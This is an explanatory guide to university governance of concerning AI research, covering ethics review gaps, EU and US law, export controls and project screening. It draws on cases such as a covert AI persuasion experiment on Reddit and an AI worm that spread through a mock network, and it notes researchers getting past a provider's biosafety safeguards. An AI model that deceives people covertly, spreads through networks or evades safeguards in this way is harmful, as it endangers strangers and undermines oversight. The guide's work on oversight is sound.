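# How universities can govern AI research that raises public concern

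## What a university controls, and what its ordinary ethics review leaves out

Universities build and study artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of that work has alarmed the public. The systems that cause most concern can persuade people, break into computers, help design biological material, or act online for long periods without supervision. In 2025, University of Zurich researchers drew complaints for posting AI-generated messages on a Reddit forum whose members had not agreed to take part in an experiment (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). A year later, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. It broke into almost 75% of a mock company network within seven days without human help (Goldman, *A new AI-powered computer worm could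 prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*, 2026).

Both projects used a research AI system, meaning an AI model, or a program that runs on one, made or tested for study rather than as a product. The worm was also an agent, a system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running code or using websites. Several people in a university help decide whether work like this goes ahead and on what terms, but most of them see only part of the work.

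### Who decides what

No single office follows a research project from the first idea to the published paper. Universities usually divide authority as follows, though titles and powers vary by university and country.

| Who | What they decide | Where the power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator (the researcher who leads a project and answers for it) | The question, the method, the team, and usually when and where to publish | Needs other people's signatures for grants, contracts and research on people |
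| Department | Hiring, laboratory space, supervision of students | Seldom approves individual projects |
| Ethics committee (the body that reviews research involving people) | Whether a study on people may proceed, and with what changes | Has little or no say where a project has no human subjects |
| Research office (the central administration for grants, contracts and research compliance) | Whether the university applies for a grant or signs a contract | Sees little of the work that needs no outside money |
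| IT security | Conditions for using the campus network; can disconnect a machine | Sees network traffic, not research plans, and has less reach over rented cloud computers |
| Legal counsel | Advice on liability, contracts and statutes | The officer who asked for the advice takes the decision |
| Press office | What the university announces, and how it answers reporters | Often hears of a project only when the paper is ready |

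A project can go ahead without triggering any of these controls. A doctoral student who downloads a free model and tests it on a laboratory workstation needs no grant, contract or special network access, so the research office and the university's lawyers may first learn of the work from a journalist.

The ethics committee has the firmest power to refuse research, at least in the United States, where it is called the institutional review board (IRB). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), an IRB can approve, require changes to, or disapprove any research that the regulation covers. It can also suspend a study that departs from its requirements or causes unexpected serious harm to subjects. University officials may reject a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. A dean who is uneasy about an approved persuasion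 experiment can therefore still stop it.

In other countries the committee may only advise. In *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, 404 Media quoted a Zurich spokesperson who said that the committee's assessments were recommendations without legal force and that the researchers were responsible for their own work. Swissinfo reported confusion over who was answerable. Anyone judging a university's conduct should find out early whether its committee had the power to refuse a study.

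Joint projects spread authority further. When several American institutions collaborate on a study covered by the federal regulation, they must generally rely on one IRB for the part conducted in the United States. That IRB may be at another university, so the local committee may never examine the plan in detail.

A university has much less control over the release of research than a company does. A company's researchers, lawyers, security staff and press officers all ultimately report to one management, which can stop a release the day it decides to. The company also owns the code and can usually forbid its staff to publish. Academic freedom, the convention (in some places a legal right) that scholars choose their own questions and publish their own answers, limits what a university president can order. Researchers also change universities and take their projects with them, and co-authors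 elsewhere may have their own copies of the code.

Companies don't necessarily make better decisions. The managers who can halt a release also hope to earn money from it, and outsiders may never learn what they discussed. But a company can widen its review whenever it chooses. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, give the example of Microsoft Research, which set up an ethics review programme in 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals. They add that such a broad review is rare.

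### Where human-subjects review came from

Ethics review committees are older than the principles people now cite to justify them. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, a 1966 policy required every institution with research grants from the US Public Health Service to set up a committee to check that its studies protected participants. That December, the surgeon general clarified that the policy also covered behavioural and social research.

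In 1974 Congress created a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind such rules. The commission could look back on abuses such as the experiments on concentration camp prisoners in the Second World War and the Public Health Service's syphilis study at Tuskegee. In 1979 it published *The Belmont Report*, which set out three principles. Respect for persons means, in most cases, that people enter research voluntarily and with adequate information. Beneficence means avoiding harm and seeking the most benefit for the least risk. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits.

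Federal regulations developed alongside this work. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, a history of how the federal government came to regulate social science, dates the first version to 1974, a revision to 1981 and the Common Rule to 1991. The rule is called "common" because many federal agencies adopted the same text. It stayed virtually unchanged until a major revision in 2017, which institutions had to follow from January 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

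The Common Rule covers research on people that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Universities can go further through their own policies, and IRBs sometimes claim powers that the rule does not give them. But most IRBs base their understanding of their role on the rule, and two of its provisions keep them from reviewing most of the AI work that worries the public.

### The project must study people

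An IRB must first establish whether a study has a human subject. The Code of Federal Regulations defines one as a living individual "about whom" an investigator either obtains information through intervention or interaction and then uses or analyses it, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information that identifies the person.

Whether a study meets the definition depends largely on the word "about". Bernstein and colleagues report that IRBs such as the one at Stanford, their own university, treat a study as outside the definition if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour. Most AI research there goes ahead without IRB review. On that reading, a study could have an agent exchange messages with strangers for weeks and still involve no human subjects, provided that the researchers recorded only how well the agent did its task. Another committee might well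 disagree, because the regulation counts communication between investigator and subject as interaction, and a message from the investigator's agent is arguably such communication. For federally supported work, the head of the agency concerned makes the final decision on whether the regulation applies.

Personal data can bring an AI project back under review. A team that trains a model on identifiable medical records is using private information about living people, so the Common Rule may apply. The rule does not apply to records stripped of names and other identifiers if the researchers cannot readily work out who the people are. Public posts often fall outside it too, because the definition of private information depends on whether people could reasonably expect that they were not being observed or that the information would not be made public.

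The Congressional Research Service has raised questions about this part of the rule. It notes that AI makes it easier to re-identify supposedly anonymous data, and it suggests that policymakers consider whether present protections suffice when researchers use identifiable data to develop AI. Both concerns are about the people in the dataset. Its list of issues, updated in April 2026, does not include people whom a finished system might deceive or attack.

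### The committee should not count long-range effects

The other provision matters even when a project plainly has human subjects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an IRB weighing risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation's example is effects on public policy.

Under the same paragraph, the IRB must decide whether the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. The IRB therefore counts the value of that knowledge in the study's favour, but does not weigh the harm that somebody might later do with it.

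*The Belmont Report* divides responsibility in a similar way. It makes investigators and members of their institutions responsible for thinking ahead about the benefits and risks of a particular project, and leaves the longer-term benefits and risks of new knowledge from scientific research in general to "the larger society".

There is a sensible case for leaving the later uses of research out of an IRB's review. An IRB needs only five members, including at least one from outside the sciences and at least one with no other tie to the institution. Such a group can judge whether a consent form is honest and whether a questionnaire will distress people, but it has no special skill in predicting how others will use published results. If it could refuse a study for its possible influence on policy, it could refuse almost any study that was politically awkward. With AI systems, however, misuse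 is often the main risk, and it can happen quickly because a person who downloads a working attack program can use it the same day.

### Example: a hacking agent on the laboratory's own machines

A computer science group with a federal grant builds an agent that searches a network for weaknesses, breaks in and copies files. The group tests it on a dozen of its own machines, with invented user accounts and files.

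The project is research in the regulatory sense because it is a systematic investigation that aims at general knowledge. But it has no human subjects, since it uses no living person's behaviour or private information, so the IRB has nothing to review. If the principal investigator asks, the IRB will probably send a short notice that the work is not human-subjects research. Under the Common Rule, the group may then run its tests, publish its paper and post its code for anyone to copy.

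If the group instead has the agent send deceptive emails to forty university employees to see who gives up a password, those employees become research subjects. The IRB will ask about consent, deception, and what happens to the passwords. It still won't consider whether a stranger could use the published agent against a hospital.

A university's statement that a project was "not human-subjects research" does not mean that anyone found the project safe.

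### How much room the rule leaves

In the first version of the example, the agent could escape the test network and damage other people's computers, or a reader could rebuild it from the paper. The long-range exclusion fits the second risk much better than the first.

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US health department, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that IRBs identify and try to reduce risks to living people who are not subjects but whom the research exposes to harm. The recommendation applies at least when those risks exceed the ordinary risks of daily life. The committee cited as a precedent the reparations that the US government began making in 1975 to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from men in the Tuskegee study.

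SACHRP proposed that committees consider how probable a harm is, how large, how foreseeable, and how directly it follows from the research. It called the last of these "causal proximity" and illustrated it with a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. If the study stigmatises the families, the harm is direct, and an IRB can ask for a better design. If legislators later use the results to justify surveillance of such families, the harm depends on other people's choices and is outside the IRB's concern. A hospital outage caused by an escaped AI agent would be a direct harm by that test. An attack by someone who had read the paper would probably count as remote, even if it happened soon afterwards.

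The advice has two weaknesses for AI research. It does not bind any university, and SACHRP was addressing the review of research that already involves human subjects. The hacking agent project involves none, so even an IRB that followed the advice fully would never see it.

Universities do have committees for some hazards that threaten people outside a study. SACHRP mentions radiation safety committees, and institutional biosafety committees for work with synthetic genetic material and other hazardous biological agents. These committees deal with physical materials, so a model that proposes genetic sequences may not come before a biosafety committee until somebody wants to synthesize one of those sequences.

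To close this gap, a university needs a societal-risk review, which examines the harm a project may do to people who are not its subjects, and a way to make researchers go through it. Bernstein and colleagues observe that checklists and drop-in advice reach only researchers who volunteer, and that conferences that ask for an ethics statement do so only after the work is finished. They call funding "a rare moment of institutional leverage", and Stanford uses it by requiring researchers to complete its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) before certain grants are released. The student with a free model and a workstation would escape this review too, because they need no grant.

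### Openness and caution

A university always has two duties to the public in this work, openness and caution. Openness means publishing results, sharing code, and giving other researchers enough detail to repeat the work and check whether it holds up. Caution means delaying a project or a paper, restricting who can have the details, or refusing to do the work. The two duties conflict most often in dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm. According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*, the Toronto team told Canadian authorities about its findings before publishing its paper, and withheld operational details from it.

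Doctoral students usually need results they can show in a thesis, and researchers need publications for promotion and for their next grant, so both have reasons to defend openness. Researchers and students seldom have similar reasons to defend caution, so it is often neglected unless the university makes a named person responsible for it.

Researchers have several ways to be cautious short of refusal. During an experiment, they rely on containment, the technical and organisational limits that keep a system under test from affecting anything outside the test. When they write up the work, they can practise withholding, which means publishing the finding without the details, code or data that would help someone do harm. If they find a weakness in other people's software, they can use coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix it before telling the public.

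A university can make the system itself available through staged release, moving to each new stage only if the previous one went well. It can also offer structured access, which lets people use the system under conditions without receiving a copy. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Once other people have copies, the university has no practical way to get them back.

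## Finding out which laws, funder rules and contracts apply

The research office should run these checks while a project is still a proposal, because the university can do little about the legal consequences once a laboratory has posted a model or signed a contract. The principal investigator needs to tell the office where the team will build and test the system, how much computing the training will use, whether anyone will make or alter a biological agent, who is paying for the project, who will have access, and what the team plans to publish.

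The office should check the relevant laws first, because no funder can waive them. If the project studies people, these laws include the Common Rule or its local equivalent. The office should then read the funder's terms and any sponsor contract before anyone signs, because a clause about publication can change how US export law treats the results.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems and models supplied or used in the EU, including many from elsewhere. Two exclusions in Article 2 exempt most university research.

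Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Under Recital 25, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, any other AI system remains subject to the Act even when scientists use it for research. A laboratory that runs an experiment with a commercial chatbot therefore can't rely on the exclusion for the chatbot.

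Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing or development on an AI system before it goes on the market or into service, according to *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and under Article 2(7) EU data protection law applies throughout.

If a university in the EU repeated the Zurich experiment and had an agent post persuasive messages on a live forum, it could not rely on Article 2(8), which expressly excludes real-world testing from its exemption. The team might still argue that Article 2(6) applies, because it built the agent only for science and that article has no exception for field tests. A regulator could answer that this reading would leave the rule on real-world testing with very little effect on universities. The disagreement matters for a covert study because Article 50 generally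 requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The office should get legal advice before such a test, even if the team is sure that Article 2(6) applies.

Public release can also end the protection. Under Recital 25, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system must comply with the Act once it goes on the market or into service, even if the exclusion for pre-market work covered its development. Giving a system away can count as making it available on the market, because the Act's definition includes free supply in the course of a commercial activity. A university that posts a model with a paper can argue that it isn't engaged in commerce, but that argument is harder to make if a company paid for the model and plans to sell a service based on it. The Act also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve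 prohibited practices or have transparency duties.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is in force. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Many guides still reproduce the 2024 text, so the office should read Article 2 in the current consolidated version.

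### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, which the laws define by the amount of computing used in training. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027.

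The laws mainly require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires annual independent audits for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All of these laws address very large harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, defines catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

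A university comes under these laws if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Heavier duties apply if its annual gross revenue also exceeds $500 million. Many research universities take in more than that, but their models almost always fall below the computing threshold. A cluster of 1,000 advanced AI chips of the Nvidia H100 generation would need about eight years to reach it, assuming a reasonable rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

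Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the compute count includes the original training run as well as later modifications. A laboratory that fine-tunes, or further trains, somebody else's very large open-weight model might therefore start above the threshold. The university's lawyers should check the law's wording before the laboratory releases its version, even though it would be odd to treat a small academic group as the developer of such a model.

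New York also has an academic exemption. Section 1426, in the New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026), exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The wording does not cover a Massachusetts university whose model operates in New York, and it probably does not cover a commercial service run by a New York university. Morrison Foerster found no such exemption in California's law. An Illinois university should not assume that its state copied New York's exemption.

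### US rules on dangerous biological research

The United States controls risky biology largely through conditions on federal money. Outside the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins, the country has no overarching federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The funding conditions have changed since 2024, so older university web pages may describe rules that no longer apply.

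The U.S. government's *USG Policy Oversight DURC PEPP*, issued in May 2024, covered dual-use research and work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Separate, voluntary guidance in the policy encouraged universities to oversee in silico (computer-based) research that could produce models "directly enabling" the design of such a pathogen or of a novel agent or toxin, whoever paid for the work.

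The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). One day earlier, the White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) directed officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, but they took 441 days.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dates from 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society.

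The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs novel forms of biological agents, unless the research involves an "entity of concern", such as a country or foreign institution that the government has listed. The policy does apply when a proposal includes plans to use computational results to create or modify a dangerous agent.

Computational biologists still have duties under the policy, because its definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. A university that receives federal life-science funding must evaluate all its life-science research against the policy's definitions, regardless of who funds the work. Principal investigators who apply for federal money must attest in writing whether their research is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work. If a federally funded project may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function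 research, the investigator must stop the work immediately and notify the university's reviewers and the funder within 24 hours. A university that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Under the U.S. government policy, the university has until 16 January 2027 to set up a review body of at least five life-science experts and name an official contact. One passage of the policy applies these duties only to institutions whose federally funded research has gain-of-function potential, but another applies them to every institution with any federal life-science funding. Following the broader version is safer until agencies say otherwise.

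The rules are still incomplete. NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, issued a notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that kept flagged projects paused until the agency set its own requirements. NIH's guidance was due by 17 November 2026, and the research office should look for it before relying on the July text alone.

A university can therefore build and release a model that designs dangerous agents without breaching the prohibition, provided that no entity of concern takes part. This limit is defensible because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, somebody has to make and test a design before anyone knows whether it works. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 also tightens control at that step by requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers,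 which must check customers and the sequences they order.

These conditions are limited because they bind only institutions that take federal money, while anyone can download an open-weight model. The National Academies, which held a workshop on the subject in April 2025, described the existing dual-use frameworks as a poor guide to the risks and benefits of computational studies. The 2026 policy drops the earlier recommendation that universities oversee such models and leaves a federal group to monitor the field.

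Universities can still write their own rules. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), the policy of the Van Andel Institute, a US biomedical research institute, includes a procedure for identifying purely computational work that federal rules did not cover. The new federal policy also does not routinely require anyone to keep results secret. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency, states that the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

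### US export controls

US export controls can require a licence before software, technology or goods leave the country, or before a foreign student in an American laboratory receives controlled technology. The 2026 biology policy expressly leaves these controls in force.

Most university research avoids export controls through the fundamental research exclusion. The main version is in section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers. It covers technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics, as long as such results are ordinarily published, the researchers intend to publish theirs, and they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. The exclusion does not cover controlled technology that a sponsor provides at the start.

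A university can lose the exclusion by accepting a restriction on publication, such as a sponsor's general right to approve or refuse it. The sponsor may still review a paper to check that it does not reveal the sponsor's own confidential information, or to protect patent rights if the review causes only a temporary delay. The results can qualify again once the restriction expires or the parties remove it. The State Department's separate rules for military technology contain a similar exclusion, which a university can also lose by accepting limits on publication.

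A decision to withhold work can have the same effect, even if nobody outside the university requested it. Under a note to section 734.8, technology or software becomes subject to the regulations once a researcher or institution decides to keep it restricted. A group that publishes a paper about a hacking agent but withholds the code keeps the exclusion for the paper but may lose it for the code.

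Whether the group then needs a licence depends on what the code does, who receives it and where. Much ordinary software can go to most countries without one. But the control lists include some technology for producing pathogens and for software that breaks into computers, and a careful laboratory is likely to withhold such material. The university's export-control officer should classify the withheld files before the team shares them with a co-author abroad or a foreign student.

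Posting a file publicly can take it outside export regulations, while sending it privately to a trusted colleague may require a licence. A university that withholds something should therefore budget for export advice, and should not publish dangerous code to avoid the paperwork.

It is less clear whether the exclusion covers coordinated disclosure. Researchers who choose on their own to wait until a software company has fixed a flaw still intend to publish, so they have a good argument that it applies. If they sign an agreement that lets the company choose the date, they have accepted an outside restriction on publication. A biology grant can raise the same problem, because the U.S. government policy allows funders to require limits on sharing information as part of a risk-reduction plan.

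### Funder conditions

Funders can require more than the law does and withhold money until researchers comply, as Stanford does with its ESR. The EU does this on a larger scale through its ethics appraisal. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) examines how the appraisal worked for fellowships, doctoral training networks and European Research Council (ERC) grants under the EU's 2014–2020 research programme.

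Applicants first completed a self-assessment checklist, which included dual use and misuse as well as human subjects and personal data. At least two independent experts usually screened each proposal that was in line for funding, although ERC staff could first exempt a proposal with no apparent issues from full screening. Serious or complex cases went to a full ethics assessment, for which applicants usually had to supply more information. The experts could clear a proposal, clear it on conditions or, very rarely, reject it. Some conditions required the project to appoint an independent ethics adviser.

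The experts found 18,283 issues across the three schemes, while the applicants had declared 8,002. In the physical sciences and engineering, which included information science, the experts found more than three times as many as the applicants had declared. These figures exaggerate the gap for proposals in general, because Buljan and colleagues analysed only proposals that the experts had cleared conditionally, and left out those where applicants had dealt with the issues properly. Still, a research office should have someone outside the team read the checklist before it goes to the funder.

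Researchers had to meet about three-quarters of the ERC's requirements before signing the grant agreement, but almost all the requirements for fellowships and training networks were due afterwards. Horizon Europe, the successor programme, keeps the sequence of self-assessment, screening and assessment, and its checklist includes questions about AI.

### Sponsor contracts and model providers' terms

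Companies that sponsor research usually ask to see papers before submission. A delay of one to three months is common and gives the company time to file a patent. A veto over publication is much more serious because it can allow the company to suppress an unwelcome safety finding and can jeopardise the export exclusion. The research office should refuse a veto and make sure the company's silence at the end of the review period counts as consent.

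A contract can also require a university to share its research outputs. If the agreement lists a trained model as a deliverable, the university may have to give the company a copy even after deciding not to release the model to the public. Some grants require researchers to share data or code. A university that might need to withhold something for safety should reserve that right in the agreement and specify what the sponsor may do with any copy it receives.

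The research office may never see the terms that a student accepts when opening an account with a model provider. Providers commonly forbid trying to get around safeguards, and some forbid using a model's output to train a competing model. A provider can close an account in the middle of a study.

Being a scientist does not excuse a breach. In a September 2026 report described by the Congressional Research Service, the AI company Anthropic said that "working scientists" had circumvented its biosafety safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. Researchers who want to test safeguards should get written permission or join a programme that allows it. OpenAI, for example, has offered up to $50,000 in a competition to defeat ChatGPT's biosafety protections.

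### Worked example: an open-weight biology model with a corporate sponsor

A New York university with NIH funding plans to use 10²³ operations to train a model that proposes new protein sequences. A drug company will pay, and its draft contract would give it 90 days to review papers and the right to refuse release of the model. One doctoral student on the team is a foreign national on a student visa. The team plans no laboratory work and wants to let anyone download the model.

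The company's veto is the most urgent problem. If the company gives it up, then on these facts none of the American rules below prohibits the team from posting the model, even if the model can design something dangerous. The university has to decide for itself whether the team should post it.

| Check | Result on these facts | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training and laboratory testing are outside the Act. Release to users in the EU needs legal advice because of the company's commercial interest. | A field test in the EU, or a product based on the model |
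| State frontier-model laws | Not covered. Training uses one-thousandth of the threshold, and New York exempts academic research. | Fine-tuning a model that is already above the threshold; for the exemption, a commercial service |
| US biology policy | No prohibition. The university must evaluate the project, and the investigator must attest if the team seeks federal money. | A plan to make or alter a dangerous agent, or a partner on the government's list of concern |
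| DNA purchasing rules | No duty while the team orders nothing. | Any order for synthetic DNA, which must go to a certified supplier |
| US export controls | The veto would forfeit the exclusion, and the student might need a licence to see controlled technology. | Removing the veto restores the exclusion; withholding the model can bring the model back under the rules |
| EU ethics appraisal | Does not apply without EU money. | An EU grant, which brings a self-assessment covering misuse |
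| Sponsor contract | Accept the 90 days only for patents and the company's own secrets. Refuse the veto. Reserve a right to withhold for safety. | A clause that makes the trained model a deliverable |
| Model provider's terms | No issue if the team uses only its own model. | Using a commercial model to write training data, or testing its safeguards |

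## Screening projects for risks to people outside the study

A university can't examine every AI project closely, so it needs a quick way to pick out the few that should get a societal-risk review. A short form is enough for this first step if researchers use it to report what they know the project will do, such as whether it will send messages to strangers. The form shouldn't rely on them to judge whether the project is dangerous, because researchers who have worked on an idea for a year seldom think it is.

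### Six screening questions

| Question | Why the form asks it |
|---|---|
| Will the system act on networks, websites or accounts that the team does not control? | A mistake can affect strangers before anyone on the team notices it. The same system on isolated laboratory machines is much less risky. |
| Will the project deceive people, or try to change their views or behaviour, without their agreement? | People can't refuse something that they don't know is happening. |
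| Will it find or exploit security flaws? | The owners of the software need time to repair a flaw before other people learn how to use it. |
| Could it help someone design biological or chemical agents? | Few such projects are dangerous, but the worst outcome is very large, and the US funding ban mostly leaves out purely computational work. |
| Could it identify or track individuals? | A tool that recognises people from photographs or writing style can help a stalker, even if the team trained it on public data. |
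| Will the team release anything that it cannot take back? | A review is of little use unless it happens before the release. |

The principal investigator should answer the form's questions by considering what other people could do with the system as well as what the team intends. "Unsure" should count as "yes". A "yes" to the release question should not flag a project by itself, because computer scientists routinely post their code and most of the department's projects would be flagged. The university can instead use that answer to decide which projects flagged by other questions to review first.

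The form adds to the legal checks and does not replace them.

### The Minnesota "hypocrite commits" study

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether they could slip security flaws into the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. They did not use AI, but an AI agent could now submit the same kind of flawed code in much larger quantities.

Anyone may propose a change to the Linux kernel, called a patch, and developers called maintainers decide which patches to accept. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu studied "hypocrite commits", their name for patches that fix a minor problem but introduce a bug that is hard to see. They sent theirs to the maintainers under false identities, according to a timeline by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board that Machek (2021) quoted on the kernel mailing list.

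The programme committee of the security conference that accepted the resulting paper later investigated it. Its statement, IEEE S&P (2021), counted five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. The maintainers rejected three that contained bugs and accepted one valid fix, and the researchers had sent the fifth patch by accident. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counted four patches, one of them valid, and said that none got past review. By both accounts, no deliberately flawed patch entered the kernel. The maintainers may not have spotted the flaws, however, because the committee found that they had rejected the patches for various reasons, not necessarily related to the bugs.

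The researchers did not consult their university's ethics committee (IRB) before they ran the experiment. Four reviewers placed the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One of them briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, which the programme committee admits it missed. In November 2020 the researchers tweeted the paper's abstract, and several people objected that the study had experimented on human beings. The conference chairs asked the researchers to consult the IRB only after these objections. The IRB determined that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. When the programme committee read the IRB documents the following spring, it concluded that the IRB had received too little detail about the experiment.

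The kernel community reacted in April 2021, after Aditya Pakki, another member of the group, sent patches from a different project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, thought they were another experiment. He told maintainers to reject submissions from University of Minnesota addresses by default and prepared to undo 190 earlier patches (Edge, 2021, *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*). On 21 April, the heads of the computer science department wrote that they had learned the details that day (Heimdahl and Terveen, 2021, *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research*). They suspended the research immediately and promised to investigate how it had been approved.

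Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper on 26 April, before the programme committee could vote on retracting it. They wrote that they had studied the kernel community without its consent, that they should not benefit from an improperly conducted study, and that they did not want others to copy the method.

The university said Pakki's patches were honest work of poor quality. Machek asked whether the kernel developers now owed the researchers an apology. But by then the maintainers could not easily tell a clumsy fix from a hostile one, and they had to check years of contributions from the university. They reviewed 435 patches, of which 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing, according to Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"*. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) said 85 developers did this work.

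There was a serious argument for keeping the study secret, since announcing a test changes what it measures. Lu (2021), in *An open letter to the Linux community*, explained that the team had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for flawed patches. One reply on the mailing list called the experiment "noble and brave" and argued that such weaknesses can be found only if nobody expects the test.

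The programme committee said that a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have produced equal or better evidence with much less potential for harm. It also found that the actual experiment did not convincingly support the paper's main claims, so the experiment took up maintainers' time but produced little knowledge.

Wu and Lu came to think that they should have sought approval from community leaders first, much as a company's managers approve a fake phishing email to staff. The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* are now stricter and require the explicit agreement of each developer involved in research on developers' behaviour. The developers do not consent to intentionally flawed patches.

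### The question that would have caught it

If answered honestly, the deception question would have flagged the study, because the team planned to use false names and hide the purpose of its patches.

The question about security flaws would have flagged the study too, but also the group's ordinary work of finding and fixing bugs. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions*, a 2024 paper, also describes a search for flaws in the Linux kernel. The researchers sent developers fixes for 32 flaws and reported whether the developers accepted them. Unlike the study, this project did not require deceiving anyone, so their ethics committee waived review.

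The form should ask, "Will anyone receive a message, file or code from you under a false name or with a hidden purpose?" A vaguer question, such as "Does your project raise ethical concerns?", might well have failed to flag the Minnesota study. On Twitter, one of the Minnesota researchers described the study as "a regular bug-patching process", in an answer that Linderud and Torres-Arias attached to their complaint in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. Someone who sees the work that way will tick "no" when asked about ethical concerns.

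The case also left a dispute about who should screen projects. Michael Oakes, then about to become Minnesota's interim vice-president for research, told Times Higher Education that departments should oversee computer science experiments and that applying IRB procedures to them would be misguided (*Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, 2021). He may be right about the IRB. But the department's leaders learned the details eight months after the experiment, so a department can oversee experiments only if it has a routine way of learning about them.

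### Three ways to bring a project to review

The trigger that takes the least effort to run is self-declaration, where researchers ask for a review if they think they need one. It works for researchers who are already worried, but it misses those who don't see the risk, as in Minnesota, and those who see it but fear a delay. In a study by Buljan and colleagues, EU applicants declared fewer than half of the ethics issues that experts found, even though they had a checklist.

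A mandatory form reaches people who would never volunteer for screening. Stanford, for example, withholds certain grants until researchers complete one. A university could also require the form for accounts on its computing cluster and for cloud credits, which would bring in many students who have no grant of their own.

The form still misses work on a personal laptop or a privately paid account, and new ideas that a team pursues with money it already has. The amount of computing is also a poor guide to risk. The Minnesota researchers sent their patches from free email accounts, so a university that asks only its heaviest computer users to fill in the form would miss a study like theirs. Some people will click "no" to everything, so someone in the research office should compare a sample of forms with the project descriptions.

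Referral depends on other people noticing a project's risks. Laboratory colleagues see what a team is doing, and IT staff may see a machine scanning outside networks, but neither will see much of an experiment that one student runs on a rented cloud server. Students who notice a problem may also be afraid to report a supervisor.

Referrals also tend to come late. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two others complained about the Minnesota study only after the conference had accepted the paper, months after the maintainers received the patches. According to Edge, Kroah-Hartman wrote in April 2021 that he would have to report the group to the university "AGAIN", which suggests that an earlier complaint had not reached anyone who acted on it. A university that wants referrals should publish the name of one person who receives them, keep the sender's identity confidential, and begin by talking with the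 team instead of accusing it.

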